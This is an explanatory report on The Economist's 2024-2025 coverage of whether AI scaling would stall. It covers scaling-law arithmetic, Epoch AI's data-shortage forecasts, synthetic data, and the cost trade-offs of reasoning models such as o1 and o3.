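# The Economist on the limits of AI scaling, 2024 to 2025

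## What did The Economist ask about AI scaling, and when?

In 2024 and 2025 journalists at The Economist, a British weekly, asked several times whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT would keep improving as companies spent more on building them. They also asked whether the supply of training text would run out, what might end the investment boom, and how seriously to take predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most mental work.

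The Economist almost never prints its writers' names, because its editors want it to have a single voice. Andreas Kluth, then one of its correspondents, described the exceptions in *why the economist has no bylines* (2008). They include podcasts, since listeners can hear who is talking. A "leader" is an editorial that gives the paper's own opinion, so it is safe to write "The Economist thinks" only when citing a leader. A report in the business or science pages describes and analyses, often with a slant. A podcast carries the opinions of named journalists and their guests.

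The articles themselves were not available, so this account relies on The Economist's public descriptions of its podcasts, on links and catalogue entries that confirm titles and dates, and on what other people wrote about the coverage. These sources are enough to establish what the journalists asked and when, but they are much weaker evidence of what the journalists concluded.

### Pre-training and the scaling laws

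A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building one. The developers have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. They measure error by the "loss", which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 3, using natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token.

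Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that this kind of error falls predictably with more data and computing power, as Time recounted. The version that shaped the industry came from OpenAI three years later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the team increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power ("compute"). For compute, C, spent as efficiently as possible, the curve was

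L ∝ C^(−0.050)

where L is the loss. This is a power law: multiplying C by some factor always multiplies L by a matching factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left.

| Compute (first run = 1) | Error (first run = 100) | Fall from the previous row |
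|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 |

The exponents for the other two inputs are small as well, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling either cuts the loss by only a few percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still makes this point. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data, and that returns diminish if only one of the two grows. A shortage of text would therefore hold back scaling even for a company with unlimited money for chips.

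The curve is fitted to experiments, and nobody has derived it from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range but wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Even a perfect predictor cannot always know a writer's next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, therefore adds a floor, L∞, to give L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), and treats the law as a local empirical model. The fixed percentage reduction then applies only to the part of the loss above the floor.

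The other caution, which matters more for anyone judging progress from outside, is that loss does not measure usefulness. Cutting a loss of 3 by 11% raises the typical probability of the right token from about 5% to about 7%, but no formula converts this into the chance that a model will write a working program or get a legal question right.

### Why steady returns can look like a slowdown

If a company follows the curve exactly and its first training run costs $10m, the next three steps down in error cost $100m, $1bn and $10bn at unchanged chip prices. Each step reduces error by the same proportion. Engineers who plot the results on logarithmic axes, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, see a straight line and no sign of a problem, but an investor who plots them against dollars sees a nearly flat curve.

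Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) emphasizes this point. With the 2020 exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, because the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy (one divided by the loss). The essay calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". It also notes that in the better-known "Chinchilla" study of 2022, the line bends slightly the wrong way, so improving quality takes even more compute than a power law would imply. A minimum achievable loss would produce such a bend.

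According to Forethought, the scaling laws were encouraging in 2020 because companies could still spend far more on training. A big company could afford runs thousands of times larger than any before them, and a model's value might rise much faster than its loss fell. If a slightly better predictor can do a job that the previous one could not, the revenue may justify spending ten times as much. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a link between loss and commercial value that the scaling laws do not establish.

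There is also a matter of timing. Forethought puts the compute behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's successive models, at about 70 times more with each generation. On the 2020 curve that is a fall in error of roughly 19% each time. The essay also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace a 70-fold increase takes about three years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a jump of the familiar size was not due until around early 2026, and anyone who looked for it in 2024 was likely to be disappointed even with every law intact. (Better algorithms shorten the wait, by an amount that is hard to pin down.)

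### The coverage in order

The list below includes only pieces whose title and date can be confirmed from sources other than The Economist's own article pages. It is certainly incomplete, so a gap doesn't mean the journalists had lost interest.

- 23 July 2024. The Economist's *AI Firms Will Soon Exhaust Most of the Internet’s Data* (2024) was a "schools brief", part of a series explaining AI to general readers. Its subject was the "data wall", the point at which developers have used nearly all suitable public text. Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, an opinion piece for Time ten days later, linked to the brief as one voice in a "chorus of skeptics" who thought progress was about to hit a wall. That may be harsh. An AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography lists ways around the shortage as well as the shortage itself, though an abstract of that kind is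 thin evidence.
- 28 July and 13 August 2024. A business article asked what could kill the $1trn AI boom. The same bibliography has it as The Economist's *What are the threats to the $1trn artificial-intelligence boom?* (2024), so the paper seems to have used two headlines. The abstract there names dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia, electricity supply, component bottlenecks and weak demand. The daily podcast The Intelligence took up the theme in The Economist's *AIOU* (2024), which gave $1.4trn as one estimate of corporate investment in AI infrastructure and asked what might threaten the expected windfalls. The show notes for *AIOU* link back to the July article.
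- 4 and 11 September 2024. The science podcast Babbage ran two episodes on AGI. The Economist's *AGI, part one* (2024) dealt with what the term means and whether it helps anyone understand progress. The Economist's *AGI, part two* (2024) asked whether language models were the right technology to pursue at all. For the second episode The Economist listed as guests the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models.
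- 19 September 2024. The paper published a leader, "The breakthrough AI needs", a week after OpenAI announced o1, a model that spends more computing power on each answer. The evidence for the leader is a link in the notes to The Economist's *Bulls’ AI*, a podcast on the funding of AI. The link gives the section, the title and the date, and nothing about the argument.
- 27 January 2025. A business article covered the shock to stock markets from a cheap new model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evidence is again a podcast link, in the same listing as *Bulls’ AI*.
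- 26 July 2025. The issue of that date carried three articles on the economics of superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people across the board. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about technology and the economy, discussed them at length. One was the lead article, on the claims of Silicon Valley's bosses, and another was about what would happen if AI made economic growth explode.
- 12 August 2025. The Economist's *Next top model* (2025), another episode of The Intelligence, came out days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The description placed the new model on a "neat curve of growing utility".

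In the summer of 2024 the journalists mostly asked about inputs (text, chips, electricity and money). By July 2025 they were asking what would follow if the companies turned out to be right. Few of these pieces were clearly the paper's own opinion. The September 2024 leader was, and the lead article of July 2025 presumably was too.

### The reports of November 2024

Between the September leader and the DeepSeek article, three news organisations reported that the newest models were falling short inside the companies building them.

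The Information, a technology news site, published the first story, about an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a post from that week in the newsletter Obsolete, gives the details. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion said that it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it might be no better at coding, and it looked likely to cost more to run. The employees and researchers who spoke to The Information blamed a shortage of good data, and said that AI-generated training text was making the new model resemble the old ones.

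Reuters and Bloomberg followed within days. Reuters cited three sources on delays and disappointing results at several major labs. It also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, who had been among the best-known believers in scaling. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, that researchers were now back in an age of discovery, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

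Sutskever was talking about one stage of training, and he still expected to scale something, so his claim was narrower than "AI has hit a wall", which is how many people took it. Obsolete made the same distinction, concluding that returns to larger pre-training runs seemed to be levelling off while o1 offered another, though expensive, route. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had also raised the problem of cost the month before, when he asked an audience whether anyone was really going to train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

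Nearly everyone who commented had money or reputation at stake. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less funding and fewer chips than its rivals, and Time pointed out that a breakdown in scaling would reduce that disadvantage. Its rivals had the opposite incentive. A spokesperson for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Time that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had heard such arguments at every stage and expected scaling to continue. Altman posted that "there is no wall". Marcus, who had been predicting a wall since 2022, said the systems were failing to meet the supposed laws.

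Marcus's version is hard to support from the published reports. The OpenAI employees were describing quality as they experienced it and comparing it with one famous jump. Anthropic's statement was about the scaling laws, which concern loss, so both can be true. Showing that Orion broke the scaling laws would require its loss and training compute, which neither Time nor Obsolete reported.

Epoch AI's staff gave Time a less dramatic explanation that fits the arithmetic better. Ege Erdil, a researcher there, thought that scale alone might no longer be enough and that each further tenfold increase needed its own innovations, but that this did not mean overall progress would slow. Jaime Sevilla, the group's director, recalled that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, on something like 100 times the compute (a little above Forethought's figure), and that only 19 months had passed since. He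 also had the impression, from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic, that people there had expected the next models to be able to write a PhD thesis. Sevilla estimated that another hundredfold increase would need up to a million specialised chips (GPUs). The supercomputer Elon Musk had just built in Memphis, the largest of its kind, had 100,000. If Sevilla's estimate was even roughly right, Orion cannot have been a hundredfold increase, and the 2020 curve would have predicted a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

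## Was AI about to run out of training data?

The Economist claimed in the title of its July 2024 brief that AI firms would soon exhaust most of the internet's data. The only guide to its argument is the AI-generated summary in the online bibliography. According to that summary, language models will have used up most of the high-quality text on the internet by 2028, and this "data wall" threatens to slow progress. The summary also says developers could get around the wall by filtering and ordering existing text better, having human experts give feedback on models' output, or using synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. Its example of synthetic data is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

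A study that Epoch AI had published about seven weeks earlier also had 2028 as its central forecast. It was probably the brief's source, though the summary doesn't name one.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 2028

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the stock of public human-written text with the size of the largest training sets. They put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

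Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the details in the full paper, which they first posted two years earlier and then rewrote. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes. These figures imply a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then reduced the total because only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on once duplicates are removed, and multiplied it by up to five because a developer can usefully train on the same text several times.

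So the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated training on the same text. If models train on each text three to five times, the estimate represents only 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The team averaged two projections of demand. One extended the historical trend, in which training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other was based on how much text the largest affordable training runs would need. The demand and supply curves cross in 2028.

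In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They then learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once. Both findings raised their estimate of the usable text. The forecast slipped four years in less than two years, so it deserves some suspicion. Fortune (2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, as saying that "there is a serious bottleneck here", but the team expected developers to find other sources of data, or ways to need less of it, before the text ran out, and did not predict that progress would stop.

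### Why more computing power calls for more text

The link between compute and text comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the combination of model size and training text that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used about the same compute and had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

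Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. If N and D grow in proportion, the number of tokens required grows as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore requires √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens.

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion is 20 times that, enough for a 400-fold increase in compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI had estimated, that increase would take a little over four years, so the stock would run out in 2028. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch's range.

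| Stock (trillion tokens) | Tenfold steps from 15 trillion | Increase in compute | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 44× | 2.7 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 400× | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 4,400× | 6.1 |

Demand grows so quickly that a tenfold difference in estimates of the stock moves the date it runs out by only about three years. The allocation rule matters more. Under the 2020 recommendation, which needs 1.8 times as much text at each step, 300 trillion tokens would last about five steps, compared with 2.6 under the Chinchilla rule. The worry about a data wall therefore comes largely from the Chinchilla result.

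Companies don't follow the rule exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they raised the ratio of tokens to parameters to five times the Chinchilla level, and by 2025 if they raised it to 100 times. (The larger Llama 3 model was at about ten times.) A developer that is short of text can instead keep adding parameters. In the team's rough model, this yields the equivalent of up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains flatten out, so "wall" is a misleading word for the problem.

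### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition. They had a model with 8.7 billion parameters go through 44 billion tokens four times, and compared it with one that read 178 billion tokens once. The loss of the first was only 0.5% higher. From some 400 runs they fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

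D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over a text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Even that is too generous when text is repeated many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that with enough repetition the loss on new text starts to rise, because the model memorises its training set. They got better results by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more heavily than usual and averaging the predictions of several models. They estimated that with both changes a developer could match the best result of the standard method, which also repeats text, with 5.17 times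 less text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained the model on copies of the text with random words hidden, and got a smaller gain that they judged equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also found that a shortage of distinct text hurts large models more than small ones, which the Chinchilla formula cannot represent.

Epoch's estimate of the data stock already counts several passes over the same text, so ordinary repetition would not stretch the supply further, but better training methods could. The two headline gains come from experiments on 200 million to 400 million tokens, tens of thousands of times fewer than a large commercial model uses. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that their gain will persist at larger scale, but that still needs testing.

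### Choosing text and buying it

Filtering shrinks the stock of text but makes what remains more useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes this process in unusual detail. The company's engineers started with 111 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 53 trillion. Simple rules about the form of a document cut that to 20 trillion, and software trained to judge quality cut it to 9.7 trillion. About 18% of the deduplicated text remained, within the 10% to 40% that Epoch had assumed.

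Test models trained on English web text selected by Reflection's own quality classifier needed about a quarter less compute to reach a given loss than those trained on text selected by a widely used public classifier. That saving is useful but small compared with the tenfold steps in the table.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens of private text. Adding all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, again because demand grows so fast. Using it would also gravely violate users' privacy, and the text is probably low quality and is split among competing companies. Commissioning new text in bulk is impractical too, because ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

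Companies do buy expertise. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Such purchases add almost nothing to the token count, but they are meant to teach AI models skills that people rarely write down in public, such as the steps that lead to a finished spreadsheet.

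### Synthetic data and model collapse

Much of the synthetic text used in pre-training is human text that a model has rewritten, for example by turning a web page into a lesson or a set of questions. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text.

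*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a controlled test of the method. The researchers trained small models on mixtures containing 10% to 90% synthetic text. Every mixture beat the baseline benchmark score of 13.8, and the best ones, with 60% to 80% synthetic text, reached 16.8. But the researchers found that original web text was still essential for common sense and variety of language.

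The main objection to synthetic data is "model collapse". A model's output under-represents whatever is rare in its training data. A second model trained on that output produces even fewer of the rare cases, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. OpenAI's employees made a milder version of this complaint about Orion in 2024.

The usual reply is that collapse happens only when the human text is discarded. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which more varied data, or a mixture of human and synthetic text, reduced the damage. The 2026 experiment is consistent with this, since all its mixtures kept some human text, but it tested only one round of training, and the objection is about many rounds. Forethought reports that with current methods, purely synthetic data still often does worse than mixtures that retain some human data. So synthetic data can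 greatly extend the supply of human text, but there is much less evidence that it can replace human text.

Mathematics and programming are the most promising exceptions, because a computer can often check the answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in twenty attempts. A developer can generate hundreds of attempts, run each program against a set of tests or each proof through a proof checker, and keep only those that pass. The resulting training set is much better than the model's typical output because the checker filters out failed attempts. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, trained entirely on synthetic data. Go is similar, since the rules determine who has won. An essay or a piece of legal advice has no such test, and a second model that grades it may make the same errors as the first. Even in a checkable field, the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds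 and the tests are strict enough to reject wrong answers.

### Did the shortage arrive?

Developers' published figures suggest they had not run out of text by late 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Epoch's central estimate of the stock. Reflection used 23.8 trillion. If Epoch's historical trend had continued, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. Some may have, since OpenAI and Google did not disclose figures for earlier flagship models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

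Lower demand for training text may be part of the explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor. That eases some of the pressure on the supply of text, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI used less. A company might cut back on pre-training because good text is scarce, or because it has found a better use for its chips.

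Reflection's figures point to a shortage of good text. The 23.8 trillion tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, so the model trained on its text 1.7 times on average, and more than twice for code and for science. The engineers had discarded most of the web text they collected, evidently because they thought repeating good text was better than adding poor text. Four passes through everything they kept would give 55 trillion tokens, well below the bottom of Epoch's range. Reflection is only one company, and it filtered strictly and collected only part of the web, but its figures suggest that the supply available to any single developer may be much smaller than Epoch's estimate.

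The shortage is also much worse in some languages than others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Most languages have far less text than English, and Muennighoff and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models in those languages were already short of data.

Forethought argues that a shortage of high-quality text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone with more text. It fits the complaints about data from inside OpenAI in 2024 and Reflection's decision to reuse its best material.

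## Did reasoning models replace one limit with a higher running cost?

On 12 September 2024, seven weeks after The Economist's brief on the data wall, OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning model". Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and tends to do better the longer it works. Part of the improvement therefore comes from inference-time compute, the computing power used to answer a question, rather than from more training text or a larger model. *A Breakthrough for Large Language Models Arrives*, a commentary published the following week by the business school IESE, noted that several companies had caught up with GPT-4 in the previous year and a half but none had clearly passed it. It called o1 a paradigm shift because computation was moving from training to use.

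### How a reasoning model works

Developers start with an ordinary pre-trained model and put it through reinforcement learning. In outline:

1. The developers choose problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.
2. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing a chain of steps and then a final answer.
3. A program marks each final answer right or wrong.
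4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of successful attempts becomes more probable and the text of failed ones less so.

Repeating this over many problems makes useful habits more common. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, to break hard steps into easier ones and to try a different approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI gave few details of the training. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that observers thought o1 had also learned from worked examples written by people.

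Writing out steps helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If it must answer 17 × 24 at once, it can do very little computation first. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add those two numbers. A longer chain also lets the model check the result and start again. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search, meaning that o1 tries out alternatives in the text it writes instead of using a separate search program.

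Reinforcement learning is inefficient in that it gives the model little feedback for the amount it writes. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that a model gets a correction at every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get a single score at the end. Early budgets for this stage were small, though. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1m on it for its reasoning model R1, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training one model.

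### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in America. GPT-4o, its previous flagship, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem, and to 93% when it used a scoring model to choose the best of 1,000.

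On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, o1 scored 77% against GPT-4o's 51%. It also beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison, though OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. In simulated programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from GPT-4o's 11th. When people compared answers to open-ended prompts, they preferred the preview version of o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

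OpenAI also published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so returns diminished, as they do in pre-training. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, inferred from the spacing that 100 times more compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

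Checkable answers also matter after training, as a programming contest showed. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, and finished near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Evidently the model could write many of the right programs but could not reliably identify them, and the contest's grader did that for it.

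### The test of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, try a successor called o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

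ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, at two settings.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens in total | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The high setting used about 172 times as much compute. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so o3 used the extra compute to make more attempts, not to think longer on each one. The high setting cost about $453,000 more and solved 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

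The dollar amounts are less certain than the token counts. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used the prices of related models and revised its figures as it changed which models it used for comparison. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded an original cost of $6,677 for a separate run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now gives ten times that amount for the same run.

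ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved it with any amount of extra compute. The jump from 5% supports this, although OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the test's public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. ARC Prize also said that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it would score below 30% on a harder set then being prepared.

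OpenAI never released the model in the table to customers. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on the harder set, ARC-AGI-2.

That set stayed difficult for about a year and a half. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, using a setup that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Much cheaper systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 public contest,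 at about $0.20 a puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### Paying for every answer

Software companies usually spend a lot on writing a program and almost nothing on serving one more customer. But when a model improves by computing for longer, each use costs more. Within a week of o1's release, Friedland expected huge investment in training to be followed by "heavy continuous spending on inference".

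The Economist seems to have taken up the point after the o3 test. The evidence is a short blog post, The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's o3*, which summarises an article in the newspaper. According to the post, o3 moved away from the low-cost distribution of traditional software, and Nvidia and the cloud companies stood to benefit from demand for processing power. The blogger mixes summary with opinion, so the post is decent evidence of what the article covered but not of what it concluded.

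The size of the running cost depends on where the improvement comes from. If reinforcement learning made models smarter without longer answers, companies would pay for the improvement once. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training raised the score by 6 percentage points at the same answer length, and chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Across three benchmarks, the longer chains accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. Two researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data to put the share at about half, but Ord pointed out that even with its hidden reasoning switched off, the newer model wrote answers about twice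 as long as the older model's. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, so the exact shares may not apply to others.

Ord had already offered a way to compare the two kinds of spending. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) he gave a rule of thumb:

effective tenfold steps = tenfold steps of pre-training + 0.7 × tenfold steps of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is two tenfold steps. Under the rule, each is equivalent to 0.7 tenfold steps of pre-training, for a total of 1.4. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, a model that computes 100 times longer should perform like one with 25 times as much pre-training. The 0.7 is a middle value from studies whose estimates range from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent increase in pre-training could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times.

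Suppose a company spends $100m on training a model and another $100m on running it. If it used 25 times the training compute, then under the Chinchilla rule the model would have five times the parameters and cost about five times as much to run, or $500m.

| Option | Training | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| 25 times the pre-training | $2,500m | $500m | $3,000m |
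| 100 times the inference on every answer | $100m | $10,000m | $10,100m |
| 100 times the inference on one answer in ten | $100m | $1,090m | $1,190m |

Using long reasoning on every question is by far the most expensive option, and the extra cost grows with the number of customers. Using it on one question in ten costs less than half as much as the bigger model. With these figures, the two options cost the same when about 28% of questions need long reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't require a fivefold increase in training text or $2.4bn in advance, which would have mattered to a company worried about the data wall.

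The rule also describes an average over tasks. Ord expected extra inference to help most on tasks where answers are easy to verify or where people need a long time to think, and noted that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of compute. Spending more can even produce a worse result. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, o3-pro cost about nine times as much per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as o3 but scored 4.9%, compared with 6.5% for o3.

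By October 2025 Ord was more pessimistic. He estimated from the slopes of OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Companies had been able to afford this because reinforcement learning at first added perhaps 1% to the cost of a model. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. He thought one more cheap increase in reinforcement learning might be possible after GPT-5, after which the main way to use more compute would be to generate longer and longer answers.

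Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this argument relies heavily on a few points from charts without numbers, and that a better training method can more than double the slope. Progress since then supports the reply, at least on pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index can't show how much of the rise came from smarter models and how much from longer answers.

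### Cheaper answers, larger bills

The stronger part of Epoch AI's reply is that the same performance quickly became cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Developers had trained smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones and taught models to reason more briefly, and chips had improved.

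*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in a larger set of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI cautions that such figures may make small models look better than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

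The cost of solving ARC puzzles fell even faster. A year after o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less. That comparison starts from an unusually expensive o3 setting, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 93% at $1.88 per puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people.

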